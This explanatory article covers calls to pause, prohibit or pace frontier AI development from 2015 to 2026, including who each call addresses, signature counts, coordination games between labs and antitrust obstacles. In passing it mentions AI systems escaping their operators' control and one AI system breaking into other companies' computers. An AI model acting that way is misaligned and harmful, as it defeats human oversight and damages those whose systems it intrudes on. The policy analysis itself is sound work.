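# Calls to halt AI development: who is asked to act, and what the appeal to experts accomplishes

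## What a call to halt AI development is

A call to halt AI development is a public appeal to stop, ban or slow the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers, campaigners and employees of AI companies have published several such appeals since March 2023. Most are open letters, and most rely on the reputations of their signatories, who include prize-winning computer scientists, company founders and, in one case, actors, clergy and a retired admiral.

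The appeals concern a small part of AI, the *frontier models*, which are the most capable general AI models at a given time. A general model can do many kinds of work, such as writing code, translating and answering questions about law. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, was a frontier model then but is now far behind. A developer makes such a model in a *training run*, a computation that can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. The model starts as billions of adjustable numbers with random values. It makes predictions about text and other data, and after each batch an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make its predictions slightly better. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), most researchers regard the total computation in a run as a good proxy for the power of the resulting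 model. The institute, an American advocacy organisation founded in 2014, suggested that a pause could therefore apply to training runs above some threshold of computation.

*Superintelligence* is AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several leading companies have made it their stated goal. Its opponents define it in more than one way. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the press release for the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, describes it as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the statement's context note uses "essentially all". A system could meet the looser definition well before the stricter one, so the choice of word would determine when a ban would start to apply.

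*Extinction risk*, in this debate, is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. People who worry about this risk mostly think of AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend and that nobody can switch off, or of people using AI to make a weapon such as an engineered virus.

### Four different requests

A *pause* is a temporary stop to a stated kind of AI development, either voluntary or required by law. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), whose signatories asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute pointed out that very few developers could train such systems. Other research and the use of products already on the market could continue.

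A *moratorium* is a pause that governments or a profession impose or agree on for a whole field. The 2023 letter asks the labs to pause voluntarily and, if they do not do so quickly, asks governments to impose a moratorium. Both would pause the same activity, but a voluntary pause leaves the choice with each company, which can quit the day a rival does, while no company can lawfully leave a moratorium.

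A *prohibition* here means a ban that stays until stated conditions for lifting it are met. Unlike a six-month pause, which expires unless someone renews it, a prohibition puts the burden of proof on the developer, because it continues until someone shows that the conditions hold. The 2025 statement on superintelligence sets two conditions: broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. It gives no figure for either.

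*Pacing* means deliberately controlling the speed of AI development without necessarily stopping it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for it in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "Progress will still seem fast," wrote Amodei (2026), but he wanted capabilities to grow slowly enough for work on the risks to keep up. The term does not specify what should slow down. Elon Musk endorsed the essay but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Slower research and slower release are different policies, because only slower research would limit what a company runs internally.

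A person can support one of these requests and reject another. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, signed the 2025 call for a prohibition, but he also told Hardin, who collected remarks from signatories, that "we should rapidly develop powerful AI tools" to cure diseases and solve practical problems. Someone with his views could consistently oppose a six-month pause on frontier training because it would delay some of those tools.

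The closer frontier models are to superintelligence, the less a prohibition on superintelligence differs from a pause on frontier models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) that no reasonable version of the prohibition would pause AI development or affect it much over the next few years. That argument depends on how far off superintelligence is. By July 2026, employees of the leading companies wrote that those companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, a prohibition on superintelligence might cover work that is already under way.

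News reports often lose these distinctions. On the day the 2025 statement came out, Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) used "halt" in its headline and "pause" in its text. A day later, TechCentral.ie's *'Godfathers' of modern AI join call for cooling off of superintelligence research* (2025) called it a "cooling-off period". Sympathetic specialists also varied the term, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* used "moratorium" in the heading of its item. Stuart Russell, a signatory and co-author of the standard AI textbook, said it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. He is partly right, since few people would describe a rule that companies must test drugs before selling them as a ban on medicines. But his description leaves out the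 second condition, public buy-in, which is not a safety measure.

Some coverage of the 2026 calls also overstated what they asked for. In "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published in July 2026, AI company employees requested American support for an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, accurately described this as a request for tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary". CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented it as a demand that the government slow AI down. Asking for the means to slow development is a weaker request than asking for a slowdown, and a company can endorse the former without changing its plans for the year.

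Readers also disagreed about whether Amodei's essay called for a halt. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* stressed that he was not calling for an outright halt and that pacing did not mean stopping training. Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat* said he favoured government-enforced pacing "or a full-on pause".

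### Warning, demand and addressee

A call to halt AI development has up to three parts. The *warning* is a claim about what may happen. The *demand* is what the signatories want done about it. The *addressee* is the person or body they want to do it, whether named or implied. In the 2023 pause letter, the warning covers propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilisation, the demand is a six-month pause on larger training runs, and the addressees are AI labs and, if the labs do not act, governments.

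Some calls lack a specific demand or an addressee. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of experts and public figures, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". The statement is almost entirely a warning. It doesn't say who should act, and its demand is so general that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it and keep building frontier models without contradicting themselves.

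The responses of Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, show why the parts of a call to halt AI development need separate treatment. He did not sign the pause letter, and said in April 2023 that he did not think "asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges". Less than two months later he signed the extinction statement. He accepted a grave warning but objected to what the pause letter demanded and of whom.

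The parts also call for different knowledge. Someone who has spent a career training neural networks may be well placed to judge whether a system could escape its operators' control. But the same person may know no more than a well-read outsider about the economics and politics that partly determine whether a six-month stop would help and whether the US or Chinese government would enforce it.

### Open letters and their signatures

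An open letter is a public text, addressed to someone or to everyone, that others endorse by signing. The 2025 statement is thirty words long, too short to contain an argument. Readers who want a reason to take it seriously, and journalists deciding whether to report it, have to look at who signed it. Organisers collect signatures to attract this attention.

The organisers of the 2025 statement similarly wrote in its context note that they wanted "to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. A researcher who is privately worried may stay silent for fear of being the only one. A public list removes that fear, at least for those who read it. The Center for AI Safety gave a related reason for its 2023 statement, which was that people still found it difficult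 to speak up about the most extreme risks.

A name on a list of signatories does not always mean that the person fully agrees with the letter, or even that they signed it. Staff of the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter after consulting Russell, the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories did not help draft it and learned of it only when asked to sign. The institute conceded that not all of them agreed with it completely. The text also leaked before its planned release, and people maliciously added others' names to the list. The institute then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top.

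Signature totals also need careful interpretation. The 2025 statement had a little over 800 signatures on its first day, 32,214 when Mowshowitz wrote about it, almost 65,000 in a later Future of Life Institute newsletter, and 134,015 on the institute's website in 2026. Members of the public can sign alongside the laureates, so the last figure mostly measures how many people the campaign reached. The July 2026 letter has 1,324 signatures according to Willison (2026), about a hundredth as many, but they come from employees of frontier AI companies. Neither list shows how many people saw the text and chose not to sign.

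Organisers can usually get a wider range of signatures by asking for less. The clearest case is the earliest of these letters, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", pointed to an attached document with examples, and proposed no limits. Max Tegmark, the physicist who circulated it, sought and found common ground between researchers who feared superintelligence and colleagues who felt that one-sided press coverage of the dangers was maligning their field. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, reported just over 70 signatures from AI scientists and safety researchers in the first days, and nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed the letter.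 They included all three founders of DeepMind, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2023 criticised the pause letter for asking too little. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, also signed, but he did not sign the scientists' letter of October 2026 and has argued that the incidents behind it were mainly engineering failures, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

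### The main calls, 2015 to 2026

- January 2015: the Future of Life Institute released its research-priorities letter, which contained no request for a halt.
- March 2023: the institute published the pause letter, dated 22 March, which Bengio co-signed on 29 March according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, which set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.
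- May 2023: the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, a protest movement that seeks an internationally coordinated pause on training the most powerful general systems.
- 22 October 2025: the Future of Life Institute released the statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.
- 28 July 2026: employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies published "Pacing the Frontier".
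- 12 September 2026: Amodei published his essay on pacing, to which he added a second part, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in November.
- 13 October 2026: 463 AI experts from 34 countries asked developers to keep models capable of cyberattacks off outside networks by default, as dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reported.

Only the pause letter, PauseAI's programme and the superintelligence statement ask anyone to stop building something. The scientists of October 2026 wanted containment, a public register of security failures and an international body to set standards. A developer could meet all of those demands while training ever larger models. The other texts are still relevant because they include many of the same names, and because newspapers and campaigners cite all these texts as if they made one continuous demand.

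### Two questions

The wording of calls to halt AI development partly settles whom they ask to act and whether those people could deliver what the signatories want. A request to one company may fail where a request to a government might not, and the theory of coordination problems helps to explain why. In these problems, each party would accept a joint restraint but loses by restraining itself alone. Further evidence comes from what companies and governments have done since 2023 and what became of earlier moratoria in other sciences. This evidence calls for caution, since a company that slows down after a letter may have done so because of an accident, a lawsuit or a shortage of chips.

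A list of expert signatories might give readers a good reason to believe the warning. Whether it does depends on when deference to experts is sound, and on what signatories and other AI researchers say in surveys and interviews. The list might also change public opinion, whether or not it should. Opinion polls record how many people favour a halt but cannot by themselves show why. The useful evidence on that comes from experiments that give only some participants a message about expert opinion and then compare their answers with those of the others.

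## Who each call asks to act, and to do what

### The two texts of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 calls on "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the labs cannot arrange this quickly, the letter calls on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium".

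The signatories wanted the pause to start immediately, but their letter contains no rule for ending it. They called on labs and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They did not say what should happen if the protocols were unfinished after six months. In its FAQs about the letter, the Future of Life Institute admitted that the work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It also proposed no computation threshold to define "more powerful than GPT-4".

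The letter's signatories also asked for measures that would have outlasted any pause and did not require anyone to stop training a model. They wanted developers to help policymakers create new regulators, track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, and build up auditing and certification. They also wanted liability for harm that AI causes, watermarks that help people tell real material from synthetic, and public money for safety research.

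To support their case, the drafters cited OpenAI's recent statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increase their use of computation. The signatories agreed and wrote that "that point is now."

Few of the people who could have carried out the request signed it. Fortune (2023) named Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the image-generation company Stability AI, and Connor Leahy, who ran Conjecture, a smaller lab, among the first signatories. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, an online overview, names Elon Musk as the only leader of an AI company to support the letter. It overlooks Mostaque and Leahy, but it is right that no leader of the companies closest to surpassing GPT-4 supported it. The institute's selection of prominent signatories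 includes three researchers from DeepMind and nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May 2023 is addressed to no one. The word "global" in the phrase "should be a global priority" suggests governments, but the signatories asked no government to do anything. The statement proposes no action that would start or end, so it needs no fallback. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed. The announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, added that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed but none from Meta.

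The organisers kept the statement short deliberately. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement, and quoted the organisers' hope that a succinct text would "open up discussion". If the aim was to make it respectable to talk about extinction, the organisers needed well-known people to say the word in public, and the statement did not have to be addressed to anyone.

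### From labs to governments

A year after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute (2024) had given up on those it first addressed, the developers of the most advanced AI systems. It wrote that they had shown that "their primary commitment is to speed and their own competitive advantage". It concluded that safety would have to come from outside, and that lawmakers "must have the courage to deliver".

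PauseAI, the protest movement, addresses governments from the start, and its demand is the most detailed in the series. PauseAI (2024) asks individual countries to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 "right now". It mentions the United States first, or California on its own, because almost all the leading companies are there. But it concedes that nobody can expect a country or company to give up its competitive advantage for long while others carry on, so its main request is a treaty signed by all UN member states.

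The treaty would create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Developers would need the agency's approval before deploying a model, and before training any model above a certain size. PauseAI suggests one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, as an example of that size. A much stricter rule would apply to general systems more powerful than GPT-4, which developers could train only if someone could guarantee their safety. A system would fall under the stricter rule if it met any one of these tests:

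- it has more than 10^12 parameters, which is a thousand times the size at which approval becomes necessary;
- its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations;
- its developers expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

Inspectors would enforce the rule by tracking chips, visiting data centres, monitoring energy use and rewarding whistleblowers.

Despite its name, the proposal is for a prohibition with no time limit. PauseAI accepts that making such systems safe may be impossible, in which case "we should never allow training of such systems". Even if a superintelligence were proven safe, PauseAI would permit it only under strong democratic control. The proposal has no fallback if states refuse to sign, although it lists two other measures that would slow development: a ban on training with copyrighted material and liability for crimes that people commit with a company's AI. For the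 longer term, it suggests limits on publishing more efficient training methods and on improving computer hardware, which would add university researchers and chip makers to those whose work has to stop.

The threshold has also become stricter, though its wording has not changed. When PauseAI was founded, a rule against training beyond GPT-4 would have stopped the next generation of models. Today the same rule would cover every new frontier model and many cheaper ones.

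The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* avoids that difficulty by leaving out thresholds. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in". It names no addressee, but only governments can prohibit something, so the request is implicitly to them. It does not say which governments should act, or through what law or treaty. PauseAI would have an agency decide when a developer may proceed, but the statement gives nobody the task of deciding whether scientists have reached a consensus or whether the public has agreed.

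### The texts of 2026

"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter of July 2026, was addressed only to the US government. The signatories asked it to "support an international effort" to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, because industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". They wanted work on the tools to begin immediately. The letter includes no condition for using the tools, no limit on how long a slowdown could last and no fallback if the government declines. The signatories said they turned to the government because they thought competition kept each company and each country from slowing down alone.

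Their employers supported them. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman's remark that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. In 2023 the request had been addressed mainly to the labs, with the government as the fallback. Three years later, two of those labs were backing a request to the government.

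The letter describes the proposed effort as "building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases", a phrase that shows how closely the drafters had this addressee in mind. Fortune (2026) described that work more critically, as two months in which the Trump administration had restricted and selectively released frontier models with few rules and little transparency. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the letter and analysed its wording in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thought the phrase was meant to sell the idea to the White House as a continuation of existing policy.

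In his September essay, Dario Amodei addressed his own industry first. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," wrote Amodei, and since he runs a company that improves them, he could carry out part of the request himself. His plan has three steps, each with different actors:

1. Every frontier AI company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees. They check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic would do this without waiting for others, as Outlook India reported.
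2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. The United States and other democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, which he expected to be considerably harder.

According to The Indian Express, Amodei argued that any slowdown under the plan must not allow China to overtake the United States and its allies, and he wanted restrictions on the export of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. He set no end date, but wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

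The 2023 pause letter asked governments to step in if companies failed to act. Amodei also reversed this order. He saw legislation as necessary but slow, so he thought companies should set standards voluntarily while lawmakers worked. In November he turned to the lawmakers, devoting a section of his second essay to principles for AI legislation. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reported that the section contained five elements, which Amodei meant as a minimum.

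The scientists' letter of October 2026 also calls for action by more than one party. Developers would have to isolate models capable of cyberattacks, but only states could set up the international body that would enforce safety standards. Because the isolation requirement depends on that capability, a developer would not have to isolate a model that cannot carry out cyberattacks, however powerful it was in other ways.

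### The calls compared

| Call | Addressee | Act | Start and end | Fallback | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | All AI labs | Pause training beyond GPT-4 | At once, for at least six months | Governments impose a moratorium | 31,810, open to the public |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None | None beyond "a global priority" | None | None | Hundreds of experts and public figures |
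| PauseAI proposal, 2024 version | Governments, especially the US | National pauses, then a treaty and an agency | At once, until developers can guarantee safety and control is democratic | None, but other measures to slow development | No signature list |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | None stated, governments implied | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus and public buy-in | None | 134,015, open to the public |
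| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US government | Support international work on tools for pacing | Tools now, any slowdown later | None | 1,324 employees of AI companies |
| Amodei's first essay, September 2026 | AI companies and democratic governments | Outside evaluators, joint standards and limits, international coordination | Evaluators first, no end date | Voluntary standards until laws pass | One author |
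| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | Developers, and states by implication | Isolate some models, register security failures, create an international body | Applies to models capable of cyberattacks | The international body enforces standards | 463 |

Until the summer of 2026, the calls shifted from addressing labs to addressing governments. Amodei and the October scientists then asked both companies and governments to act. The earlier shift is partly due to changes in who was writing. Of the organisations covered here, only the Future of Life Institute clearly changed its mind about whom to ask, and it explained why in 2024. PauseAI had always wanted government action. Most of the employees who signed the July 2026 letter were new to this kind of appeal, although at least two DeepMind researchers, Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton, had also signed the 2023 letter.

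The 2025 statement and the July 2026 text are both more conditional than the pause letter, but their conditions apply to different decisions. PauseAI and the 2025 statement set conditions for ending a halt. That is a heavier demand than a six-month pause, because development stays forbidden until the conditions are met. The July 2026 text is uncertain about whether to begin a halt. Its signatories say only that society "may need" to buy time, which is a lighter demand. A company that opposes any delay would have far more to fear from the 2025 statement.

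Two of the texts, the 2025 statement and the extinction statement, don't specify whom they are addressed to. This matters less for the 2025 statement, because readers can infer that a prohibition needs lawmakers. But every reader of the extinction statement can assume that someone else should act.

### How many people signed

The pause letter had more than 1,100 signatories when it appeared in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 by 5 May, and the counter on its website later showed 31,810, so the round figure of 30,000 is fair. The figure of over 50,000 refers to the superintelligence statement. The Center for AI Safety gave that figure in its newsletter in 2025, and the total has since more than doubled.

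These totals combine signatures that the Future of Life Institute checked in different ways. The institute says it reserves the label "verified" for people it has contacted directly or who have publicly declared that they signed. The other published signatures have passed an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review. These checks should remove most false entries, but the totals still include people who are not AI experts. Even the institute's selection of prominent names for the pause letter includes a children's author and professors of chemical engineering and molecular evolution, alongside some of the best-known AI researchers.

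The staff letter grew more slowly. It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote about it the next day, and 1,324 when Willison wrote about it a few days later.

A programmer with the username akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on the first day, when 867 people had signed by name and 267 anonymously (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Chief scientists and co-founders are at the top of the list, but further down are a recruiter, a content producer and an account executive, so the signatories are more accurately described as "employees of frontier AI companies" than as "AI researchers".

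Unlike the public letters, this one had a known pool of possible signatories, so we can estimate what share signed. Andrew Trask, whose calculation Mowshowitz reprinted, divided the signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because the list also includes people from other parts of Google, which has many times the 10,219 employees that Trask used. The other nine-tenths of Anthropic's staff did not necessarily disagree with the letter, since some may not have seen it in its first hours. Mowshowitz thought that a far larger share of the most senior people had signed and that the organisers had concentrated on them.

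### Breadth and precision

An open letter that asks for less can attract a wider range of signatories, as the 2015 research-priorities letter did, but each signatory commits to less.

The signature totals don't help test this, because the rules for signing differed so much. The call for a prohibition makes one of the heaviest demands in the series but has by far the most signatures, because members of the public could sign it. It is more useful to look at people who could have signed two texts and chose one. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign the pause letter in March 2023 but signed the extinction statement in May. The May statement gave the graver warning, as the word "extinction" does not appear in the pause letter, but this did not deter them. The most likely explanation is that the pause letter made a demand on their own companies, as the overview of open letters also suggests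 when it contrasts the two texts. But the texts also differed in length and organiser, and the trouble with false signatures may have made the pause letter less attractive.

The staff letter of 2026 is the best-documented case of a call worded to attract a wide range of signatories. Mowshowitz identified three choices that made it easier to sign. The drafters asked for preparation and left open whether anyone should slow down now. They used "pace", a newer word without the associations of "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown". They also did not spell out the worst that could happen, so people could sign without believing in extinction risk. In his view, the letter was on the "Pareto frontier" of such letters, which here means that the drafters could not have said more without losing signatories.

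Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, had signed the pause letter in 2023, but he thought the signatories of the new text had conceded too much. He objected first to its opening, which calls a dramatically better future possible but "not guaranteed". He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that engineers who disagreed in that way about a bridge would close it. He also found "emerging risks" ambiguous, because the public might take it to mean AI systems that break into other companies' computers, as one had just done, while a signatory might mean machines that displace humanity.

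Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was the softest sentence in the letter. He also agreed that "emerging risks" was ambiguous, but thought the drafters were right to make it so. He and Soares differed most clearly over Soares's proposed replacement, which said that society "may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred this version on its merits but believed the word "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures.

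Nobody tested that belief by circulating both versions, but the signatories' comments support it. One OpenAI employee who signed wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping". Another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". They could sign the same letter because it takes no position on their disagreement. A government that developed the tools and never used them would therefore have done everything the signatories asked.

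A precise demand is easier to check. An outsider with access to a lab's records could have found out whether the lab had trained a larger model in the six months after March 2023. It would be much harder to show that a government had failed to "support an international effort", since a single conference might count as support, and harder still to show that anyone had failed to treat extinction risk as a priority.

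Vagueness also postpones disagreements. The policy analyst Tim Fist pointed out that the staff letter does not specify what form an intervention would take. Mowshowitz replied that including this would have been a serious mistake. He may be right that more detail would have meant fewer signatures, but whoever designs the tools for intervening will still have to decide whether they should be able to stop a training run or only delay a finished model's release.

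## Why it matters who is asked

An AI lab may want every lab to pause and still have good reason to carry on itself. Whether it has such a reason depends on what it expects to happen if it pauses and its rivals don't. Two simple games show how much this expectation matters.

### Two games

Suppose two labs must each decide whether to pause or continue, without knowing what the other will do. Each outcome has a score for each lab that covers everything the lab cares about, including its profits and safety. The scores are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

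| A lab's choice | Its rival's choice | Score in the prisoner's dilemma | Score in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 3 | 3 |
| Pause | Continue | 0 | 0 |
| Continue | Pause | 4 | 2 |
| Continue | Continue | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab does better by continuing development whether or not its rival pauses. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival continues. Both labs therefore continue and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both paused. Trust doesn't help, because a lab that is certain its rival will pause still gains by continuing.

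The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that a lab that continues while its rival pauses gets 2. Each lab does best by doing what its rival does, so its decision depends on whether it trusts the rival to pause. If it thinks the rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* on average and continuing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pausing is therefore at least as good as continuing if *p* is one half or more.

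The more rivals a lab has, the more it must trust each one for pausing to be rational. Suppose a lab has four rivals and a pause only works if all four join in. The lab then needs to think there is at least a 50% chance that all four will pause. If it trusts them equally and they decide independently, it must think each is about 84% likely to pause, because 0.84 to the fourth power is about 0.5. A lab that thought each rival was 80% likely to pause would rationally continue.

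In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty above 1 for any lab that continues lowers its payoff from 4 to below 3 if the rival pauses, and from 1 to below 0 if the rival also continues, so pausing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Smaller penalties help only in the stag hunt, where a penalty of 0.5 lowers the trust a lab needs in a single rival from 50% to 25%, and in each of four rivals from 84% to about 71%.

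A penalty only deters labs that think they might face it. If inspectors caught one offender in four, the penalty would have to be above 4 to work in the prisoner's dilemma, which is more than the payoff a lab gets by continuing alone. This is one reason a joint pause needs verification.

Verification can also work without a fine, if each lab threatens to resume development when another cheats. Suppose the scores in the prisoner's dilemma are monthly and a pause lasts six months. Two honest labs get 18 each. A lab that cheats from the start gets 4 in the first month and, if its rival then finds out and resumes, 1 in each of the other five, or 9 in total. If the rival took five months to find out, the cheater would get 21. A known end date also weakens the threat, because nobody can punish cheating in the last month, and labs that foresee this have a reason to cheat in the month before.

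All this assumes a rival can make up for a month's lost work. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whose comments appear in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, expects that fully automated AI research would bring a leap like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours. If he is right, a lab that cheated for a month could be so far ahead that the threat to resume would no longer matter.

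### Which game the labs are in

The two games differ only in what a lab gains by continuing alone, and much of the debate about pausing is about the size of that gain. The gain is large if the first company to build a much better model takes most of the market. It is smaller if others can soon copy the model, and smaller still if the lab might lose control of its system and suffer along with everyone else.

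Axios called the labs' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", and Hammond wrote that American labs feel locked into one with each other and, to a lesser extent, with China. The economist Jason Furman's views in the Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026) suggest something closer to a stag hunt. Furman thinks the race has no finish line, that customers can easily switch between AI models, and that most of the economy can get by with models far short of the best. He makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best model may not be good enough. The United States and China could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma in those areas even if they are in a stag hunt over office software.

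ChinaTalk's *AI Race* also describes a race without an end but draws the opposite conclusion, that the United States has to compete. The aim in such a race is to be ahead at all times, as Britain and Germany tried to be when they built battleships before the First World War.

Labs in a stag hunt need reassurance that the others will pause too, which public commitments and inspectors can provide. An open letter might also help, since a lab whose chief scientist has signed one is presumably more likely to pause. If the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance is not enough, and someone has to change the payoffs.

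Commentators don't always separate stag hunts from prisoner's dilemmas. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) says the 2023 pause letter failed because no lab could be confident the others would follow, which describes a stag hunt. But Felstead also quotes a paper by Amanda Askell and others on problems in which each party believes it is in its interest to defect, which sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma. Inspectors might have been enough if the labs lacked confidence in each other, but if the labs wanted to defect, inspectors without penalties would mostly have failed to stop them.

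Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a company that cared only about its own payoff would keep going even if the others paused. The offer suggests that Anthropic believes it is in something more like a stag hunt, where each company does best by pausing if the others pause too. However, a company also risks little by making an offer that nobody is likely to accept.

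### What each addressee can do

**A single lab** controls its own training runs and can stop them today. Felstead sees little legal risk in this, because American competition law punishes agreements and a lab that stops alone has not made one. But the lab can't stop anyone else, and Anthropic wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. A lone pause needs no verification to take effect, but rivals who can't check it may suspect that the lab is still training models in secret. Amodei's embedded evaluators could resolve that suspicion, and *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that a company can admit them without coordinating with its competitors.

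A lab that stops alone also sends a signal. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the labs are not in a prisoner's dilemma and that when one person or lab stops, it is easier for others to stop too. His argument holds in a stag hunt. If one of a lab's four rivals visibly stops for good, the lab needs to trust only the other three to stop, and the confidence it needs in each falls from 84% to 79%. If three have stopped, it needs only 50% confidence in the last. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, the rivals of a lab that stops learn only that they have one fewer competitor.

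**All the labs together** could slow all frontier AI development, at least until a newcomer caught up. Their main obstacle is American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and courts condemn some of these, including agreements between competitors to limit output, without hearing any justification. A joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

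Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that a lab should pause work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other labs should then pause work on similar models. Felstead finds that the legal risk is low if each lab decides for itself under public pressure, higher if each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, and highest if the labs sign a formal agreement with each other. Even a court willing to hear a justification might not accept safety as one. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument of an engineers' association that competitive bidding endangered the public.

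In the games, rivals need clear terms, inspections and penalties before they can trust one another, but these are also the best evidence that an illegal agreement exists. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no leaked documents. The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and they treat Amodei's remark that some coordination would need a waiver as a sign that the companies knew of the legal risk.

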